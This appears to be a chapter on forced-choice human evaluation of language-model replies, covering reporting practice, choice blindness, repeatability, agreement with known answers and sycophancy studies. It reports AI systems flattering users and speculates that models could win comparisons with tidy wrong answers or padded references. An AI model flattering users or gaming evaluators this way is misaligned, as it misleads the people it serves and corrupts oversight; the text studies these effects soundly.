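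For an overall comparison, it is usually better to spread the choices over more prompts than to collect several judgments of each response. Steen and Markert found that, for the same number of judgments, studies in which each person rated different documents had more statistical power than studies in which several people rated the same ones. Studying disagreement between evaluators still requires several judgments of each response.

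It would be defensible to conclude from the politeness study that evaluators in the US and UK preferred short replies from three 2024 models to replies from paid online participants in about 66% of choices across 13 stories about feedback. A margin of error of five points would be more realistic than the simple test's four, because it partly accounts for the same evaluators, scenarios and writers appearing in more than one choice.

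### What to report

Steen and Markert examined 95 human evaluations of summarisation systems published from 2017 to 2019. Only 26 fully described how the researchers divided the work between people. Many gave the number of judgments per summary but not the number of people. Three judgments of each of 100 summaries could come from three people or from 300, and the results of these two designs should be interpreted with very different amounts of caution.

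| What to state | What others can check with it |
|---|---|
| The exact question, instructions and answer options | What evaluators were judging |
| Model versions, dates, prompts, temperature and samples per prompt | Which models and settings the result covers |
| Who wrote the human responses, their pay and their instructions | Whether the human side was a fair comparison |
| Any responses the researchers edited or discarded | Whether they selected one side more carefully |
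| Numbers of evaluators, prompts and choices, and how many choices each evaluator made | How much clustering to expect |
| How evaluators were recruited and paid, and whom the researchers excluded | Whose preferences the result describes |
| How often each source appeared first, and its share in each position | Whether order affected the result |
| The full statistical model, with intervals and variances | Whether the analysis allowed for repeated people and prompts |
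| Direct tests of any differences claimed | Whether one share is really higher than another |
| The planned sample size and the smallest effect it could detect | What a null result means |
| Which comparisons the researchers planned in advance | Whether they picked the best of many results |

A standard form can help researchers remember these details, but they still have to fill it in properly. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a test of how well models judge Quebec French sentences, includes an evaluation datasheet. It reports twelve paid non-expert evaluators but gives no value for statistical power, leaving the answer as "a statistical power of X".

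The most useful thing to publish is the raw data, with one row per choice, anonymous codes for the evaluator, prompt, writer and model, and the position of each response. If the files that Zhao and Hawkins released include these codes, anyone can check the gap between 75% and 66% for each evaluator, or whether one of the three models accounts for most of the 66%.

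## How far the choices can be trusted as a measure of quality

Even the best analysis can show only that evaluators chose the models' replies about 66% of the time, not that those replies were better. Some evaluators may have had no settled preference and might have answered differently on another day. Others may have firmly preferred something that does Jenny no good. Asking people the same question again can reveal unsettled preferences. To find out whether people prefer better replies, researchers need a separate measure of quality, which is easy to find for a logic puzzle but hard for feedback on a poem.

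### Swapping people's choices

People can fail to notice when someone changes their choice, which psychologists call choice blindness. In a 2005 experiment, people chose between faces, and the experimenters secretly switched the chosen face for the other one. People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and often gave detailed reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether the same thing happens with AI responses. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short responses. After half of these choices, a new page displayed a response, described it as the one they had chosen, and asked them to explain why. On four of these pages, it was actually the response they had rejected. Participants did not notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

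One participant compared two explanations of why people call Lucifer the "morning star", and chose the one about the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

The experiment doesn't show that these people chose at random. The page displayed one response without its label or the other response, so participants had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. Someone who would choose the Venus explanation nine times out of ten could still fail to remember that.

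Some participants probably noticed more than they reported. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that the response wasn't the one they had chosen, so criticising the response didn't count. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. In some cases, the written reasons matched the response the person had originally chosen. A paid worker who sees the wrong text may assume the software is faulty and carry on.

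It may also have been hard to tell which response in each pair was better. The pairs came from a public dataset that records which response an earlier evaluator preferred, and Wu's participants chose the same response only 56.1% of the time. If two responses seem equally good, people have little reason to care which one the page displays.

The experiment gives more reason to doubt people's explanations than their choices. Participants' reasons for swapped responses were no different in length or timing from their other reasons. A researcher who asks evaluators why they preferred a response may therefore get a fluent answer that has little to do with the choice. For the same reason, asking "Is this the reply you chose?" is a poor way to catch misplaced clicks.

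### Asking the same people again

Repeating the question tests more directly whether a choice was arbitrary. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten participants who returned after three days chose the same response as before in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Random clicking would give about 50%. Strong preferences were repeated more often than slight ones, by 15 percentage points, but with only 46 strong and 29 slight preferences, that gap could be due to chance.

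A repeat rate of 68% is better than it sounds. If an evaluator has a probability $p$ of choosing reply A each time, the chance that two of her choices match is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which is 68% when $p$ is 80%. So a person with a fairly clear preference will still contradict herself in about a third of repeats. However, 68% could also mean that 36% of preferences are completely fixed and the rest are coin tosses. We would need more than two answers per pair to tell these apart.

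The figure is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 77%, which would be wider if it accounted for the choices coming from only ten people. Repeatability could well be lower in a politeness study, where evaluators have less at stake in judging, for example, a poem that a stranger requested. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were judging answers to their own questions, and the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially.

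Even if individual choices are unstable, a clear majority for the models' replies is still evidence of a real tendency in the group. But a single choice is weak evidence of what a particular evaluator would want next time. This limitation matters more when a researcher uses the choices to personalise a model, or to find the few scenarios in which people beat it.

### Noise or taste

When two evaluators disagree, one may have been careless, or they may want different things. The expert graders in GDPval agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and that figure alone can't show which explanation is right. The table shows three invented groups of evaluators comparing a kind reply with a blunt one.

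| Evaluators | Share for the kind reply | Same person agrees with herself | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses the kind reply 60% of the time | 60% | 52% | 52% |
| 60% of people always choose it and 40% never do | 60% | 100% | 52% |
| Two thirds choose it 80% of the time, one third 20% of the time | 60% | 68% | 52% |

The two groups have the same preference share and the same agreement between people. They differ only in how often a person gives the same answer when asked again, so a study in which people answer each question only once can't distinguish them. The difference matters in practice because nobody in the first group would mind much which reply they got, while giving everyone in the second group the kind reply would disappoint 40% of them every time.

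Much of the disagreement between evaluators probably isn't noise, though statistical methods often treat it that way. Wu cites research in which evaluators' preferences diverged in over 30% of examples because of systematic factors rather than random error. But not all disagreement is a matter of taste, because a single evaluator can be almost as inconsistent as a group of people. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) reasonably expects a group to be less consistent than a language model, because each person has their own preferences while the model makes every judgment itself. Its measure of inconsistency was 1.25 for the human evaluators and 0.32 for GPT-4o, as expected, but 1.14 for Llama 3.1 70B.

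Collecting more choices solves the problem if people disagree because their choices are noisy. If they disagree because their tastes differ, more choices only give a more precise average of those tastes, and the researcher should find out who prefers what. In the politeness study, repeating a few pairs in a second session would help to show which kind of disagreement is more common.

### Checking choices against known answers

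Even perfectly repeatable choices could favour the worse reply. The best human evidence on this comes from arguments about problems with known solutions. Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, collected 279 written arguments from teams working on 17 problems, including syllogisms, reading comprehension and an estimate of the number of sweets in a jar. Evaluators read a problem and two arguments, then chose the team that had justified its answer better, without knowing which answer was correct.

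When the two answers differed in accuracy, 218 novices from Mechanical Turk chose the argument for the more accurate one 62.2% of the time. Experts, who had experience of teaching or research in logic and critical thinking, did so 74.4% of the time. Choices are therefore evidence of accuracy, and experts' choices are considerably better evidence. Novices chose the less accurate side in more than a third of comparisons, but not all of these choices were mistakes, because the question was about justification and a team can argue well for a wrong answer.

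Evaluators agreed with each other more than they agreed with the correct solutions. If every novice had a 62% chance of picking the more accurate side in every pair, two novices would agree about 53% of the time. They agreed 71% of the time. The same calculation predicts 62% agreement for experts, who agreed 81% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the agreement figures may include pairs in which both answers were equally accurate. Still, it suggests that evaluators shared a preference for something besides accuracy, such as clear writing. In pairs where the clearer argument was wrong, adding evaluators would have made the wrong result look more certain instead of correcting it.

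### What agreement shows in CrowdRAG-25

A much larger study measured agreement between people's judgments, without correct answers to check them against. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) studied answers of about 250 words that were based on search results and cited them. People wrote 903 of these answers and GPT-4o wrote another 903. The researchers recruited 420 people to compare pairs of answers on 65 topics. The resulting dataset, CrowdRAG-25, contains 47,320 human judgments, but these come from 6,760 readings of a pair, because people answered seven questions each time. Only the question about overall quality was a forced choice.

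Gienapp and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The table shows the results for overall quality.

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Pairs, all evaluators | 0.17 |
| Pairs, without the least competent evaluators | 0.39 |
| Pairs, without those evaluators or the hardest pairs | 0.47 |
| Ratings of single answers, with the same correction for competence | 0.19 |

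The rise in agreement from 0.17 to 0.47 is less impressive than it looks. The software estimates competence largely from how often people agree with others, so removing those with the lowest scores is almost bound to raise agreement. It may also remove careful people with unusual tastes. Leaving out the hardest pairs has a similar effect, because evaluators had mostly failed to reach a majority on them. This was somewhat justified, since three of the researchers judged 30 of those pairs themselves and hardly agreed either.

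The comparison with single ratings is fairer because both methods used the correction for competence. Agreement was about twice as high for pairs as for single ratings, although the test of single ratings covered only 47 answers. This supports asking people to compare responses instead of rating them one at a time.

Gienapp and colleagues conclude that human comparisons are reliable and cost-effective compared with the alternatives. Human judgments cost about 6 cents each, while GPT-4o's cost less than half a cent, so the case for using people depends on the value of their judgments.

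Evaluators can judge reliably and still be wrong about accuracy. The researchers left out factual correctness because evaluators would have had to compare each answer closely with its sources. One question was labelled "topical correctness", but it asked which response better answered the query. Evaluators gave GPT-4o's answers an average grade of 4.2 out of 6 for overall quality and the human answers 2.8. This shows a strong preference, but GPT-4o could have invented facts without losing many votes.

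Evaluators generally found GPT-4o's answers easier to follow, although a standard readability formula placed them at university level and the human answers at high-school level. The formula measures only the length of words and sentences, so GPT-4o may have organised its answers better. It's also possible that evaluators who liked an answer favoured it on every question, which would have been easy to do because all seven questions were about the same pair.

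### A correlation of 0.9, but with models as judges

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, report the most encouraging result for pairwise comparisons. They collected language models' answers to questions from five benchmarks, including school mathematics and graduate-level science, and asked a judge to choose between pairs of answers without seeing the benchmarks' solutions. They then used a Bradley–Terry model to rank the language models from these choices and compared the ranking with the models' accuracy. On four benchmarks, the rank correlation was above 0.9 and 6–9% of pairs of models were in the wrong order. On the fifth, SimpleQA, 20% of pairs were in the wrong order.

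The judges were all language models, mainly OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, so the result can't show that human preferences follow accuracy. The judges also had to pick the answer they were more confident was correct, which is a different task from choosing the reply one prefers.

The study shows how a ranking can be right even when correctness can't decide many of the choices. In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong. The judge's choices in these cases still improved the ranking, partly because weaker models often kept repeating themselves after they had finished answering. When Remeli and Hardt added such repetition to an answer, the judge became much less likely to choose it, but only in these cases. Untidy form tended to accompany wrong answers, so choosing against it favored the better models.

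People might benefit from the same pattern, but a small preference for style can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that model X answers 70% of questions correctly and model Y 60%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Only X is right on 28% of questions and only Y on 18%. On the remaining 54%, both are right or both are wrong. If evaluators choose the correct answer 62% of the time when only one is correct, like Marcoci and colleagues' novices, and otherwise split evenly, X wins 51.2% of comparisons. Detecting that lead 80% of the time would take about 13,600 choices. If evaluators instead like Y's style enough to choose it in 53% of the pairs where both answers are right or both are wrong, Y wins more comparisons than X.

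Remeli and Hardt didn't test models that developers had optimised to win comparisons. Such a model might learn to write wrong answers that look as tidy as right ones, and then tidiness would no longer be a clue to accuracy.

### When evaluators can't check

Evaluators can't reward accuracy they have no way to recognise. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people assess language models' answers, evaluators tended to treat dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. This shortcut is sensible when someone has no time to look up the sources, but it means a model can gain votes by adding references that evaluators won't check.

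People's choices should be a better measure of quality when they have the relevant background information. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a small test in which eight people each compared 12 pairs of answers with this information in front of them. They judged the two answers equally good in 39 of the 96 pairs. In the other 57, their preference matched a correctness score 41 times (72%).

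That match rate is higher than the 62% for novices judging arguments, but the tasks were different and the evaluators could call a tie, which removed the hardest cases. If they had been forced to choose in the 39 tied pairs and had done no better than chance, the match rate would have been about 63%. The correctness score also came from a language model, which may make some of the same mistakes as people.

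The politeness study included no poem, so the models had to invent their criticisms, and evaluators could judge only whether these sounded like something an expert might say. In real use, a chatbot would see the poem, and a confident comment about its rhythm could be clearly wrong.

### When people prefer to be flattered

Some people prefer a response because it agrees with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or take their side. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal topic with three unlabelled AI systems. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that affirmed their views, compared with 33% expected by chance.

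Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging system were more likely to mention objective advice. Given the choice-blindness results, these reasons deserve some caution. But in a separate experiment with 391 people, participants rated a sycophantic AI higher than a neutral one for emotional support, but not for practical advice or new perspectives. People seem able to separate feeling supported from getting useful advice when asked about each, which a single question about preference doesn't allow.

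*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the responses people preferred also had a worse effect. In one experiment, 804 people read about a conflict in which most human judges had considered the user to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported the user or didn't. Those who read the supportive reply rated its quality about 9% higher than the others rated theirs, but, answering as the user, they were 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

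Another 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic version again rated its quality about 9% higher, and they were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. This experiment is closer to real use but harder to interpret, because nobody had established who was at fault, and someone who has done nothing wrong may be right not to apologise.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, created several assistants by giving GPT-5.4-mini different instructions. In a test where a simulated user kept pressing the assistant to change its answer, an "objective" version, told to put accuracy before agreement, gave the correct final answer to 81.9% of questions. The model scored 59.6% with no special instructions, and a strongly sycophantic version scored 8.7%. When 200 people each discussed topics such as a four-day working week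 with one of the assistants, the objective version received the lowest average satisfaction rating, 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the model with no special instructions.

The accuracy test and the discussions were separate, so no participant compared a correct answer with an incorrect one, and the results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The instructions may have made the objective assistant colder as well as more willing to disagree, and Naveed and Fain can't tell whether participants disliked the coldness or the disagreement. The sycophantic versions didn't get significantly higher ratings than the ordinary model, possibly because that model was already agreeable.

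These experiments mostly measured how people react to receiving support. In the politeness study, the praise was for Jenny, not the evaluators, so they had less reason to be swayed by it. A study that asked people to choose between replies about their own poems would probably find a stronger preference for flattery.

### Did evaluators pick whatever sounded nicer?

Zhao and Hawkins found very few differences between the replies that evaluators preferred and those they rejected. A text classifier could tell models' replies from human ones with 83% accuracy, but preferred replies from rejected ones with only 54%. Vocabulary differed by 0.013 between preferred and rejected replies, on a scale where 0 means identical, compared with 0.175 between models' and human replies. Politeness strategies did not differ significantly between preferred and rejected replies ($p = 0.087$).

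The evidence is mixed for their remaining guess, that evaluators simply picked whichever reply "sounds nicer". If evaluators always chose the nicer reply, preferred replies should contain nicer wording in every scenario, and the classifier should have found it more easily.

We would also expect a weak result if evaluators paid attention to the scenario. A gentle reply may suit a zero-heart poem but not a three-heart poem. If the analysis pooled all five questions, similar wording would appear in both preferred and rejected replies. A better test would have the classifier predict the choice from the hearts, the goal and both replies.

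The aligned shares of 66% to 76% also suggest that many evaluators took the scenario into account. But niceness could still explain much of the preference for models over people, because replies from the two sources may differ in how nice they are. That preference was strongest when the speaker wanted to be informative. In a separate multiple-choice task with the same stories, people with this goal often described a poor performance as bad, while models sometimes used softer wording. If the models' free replies were softer too, evaluators may have preferred them for being gentle even though the goal called for frankness.

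As the number of hearts rose, people used fewer hedges and other softening phrases and relied more on compliments. Models kept softening their replies even when the speaker liked the work. For example, one told Jenny that her two-heart poem had "room for improvement in a few places".

Zhao and Hawkins worry that listeners will take hedged praise as more negative than the speaker intended. Their evaluators could not easily notice this, because the screen showed them how many hearts Karen had given the poem, while Jenny has only the reply. An evaluator who knows that Karen liked the poem may find the hedge thoughtful, but Jenny may take it as a polite way of saying that the poem is poor.

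### Matching the evidence to the claim

A preference share can support some claims about the models' replies much better than others.

| Claim | What the choices show | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| People find the replies appealing | Strong evidence for similar evaluators, questions and replies | Repeated pairs, and choices by people who receive the feedback |
| The replies fit the scenario | Good evidence from aligned–misaligned pairs | A test of what readers understand without seeing the hearts or goal |
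| The replies are correct | Weak evidence unless evaluators can check | Known answers, or experts with the sources |
| The replies benefit the user | Very little | An experiment that measures what users do afterwards |

The choices are limited as a measure of appeal mainly because they came from onlookers rather than the people receiving the replies. A researcher could ask people to submit their own poems and then choose between a human reply and a model's. This would measure what users find attractive, including any flattery, and the result might be higher or lower than 66%.

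To test fit, the researcher could show new readers a reply without the hearts and ask them to guess how much Karen liked the poem. Suppose readers of human replies to a two-heart poem guess 2.1 hearts on average, and readers of the models' replies guess 1.4. The models' replies would then be less informative about Karen's opinion, even if evaluators preferred them. Zhao and Hawkins recommend testing whether listeners can recover the speaker's meaning. This test would take little work because the replies already exist.

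To measure correctness, someone has to check each response separately before anyone counts the preferences. The researcher can then report how often people chose the correct response when only one was correct. If that figure is close to 50%, the overall preference is almost no evidence of accuracy. For Jenny's poem, an expert would have to read it and mark which criticisms were justified, and some of the criticisms would still be matters of taste.

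The most direct measure of benefit is what people do with the feedback. A study could randomly assign poets to receive human or model feedback and have them revise their poems. Judges who don't know which feedback each poet received would then make a forced choice between the revised poems instead of between the replies.

Naveed and Fain ran a similar experiment in which 198 people wrote emails and revised them after feedback from one of the assistants. Another model graded the drafts on a five-point scale. The emails improved by about 0.3 points, with no significant difference between the assistants. But the 95% interval for the objective assistant's effect on the final emails, compared with the ordinary model's, ran from −0.13 to 0.18 points, so a difference half as large as the average improvement could have gone undetected. A study of poems would therefore need more writers or a harder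 task.

Some effects take longer to appear than a single revision. Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss personal topics with an AI every other day for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic system felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful than those with the neutral system did. Over the three weeks, they also reported being slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70.
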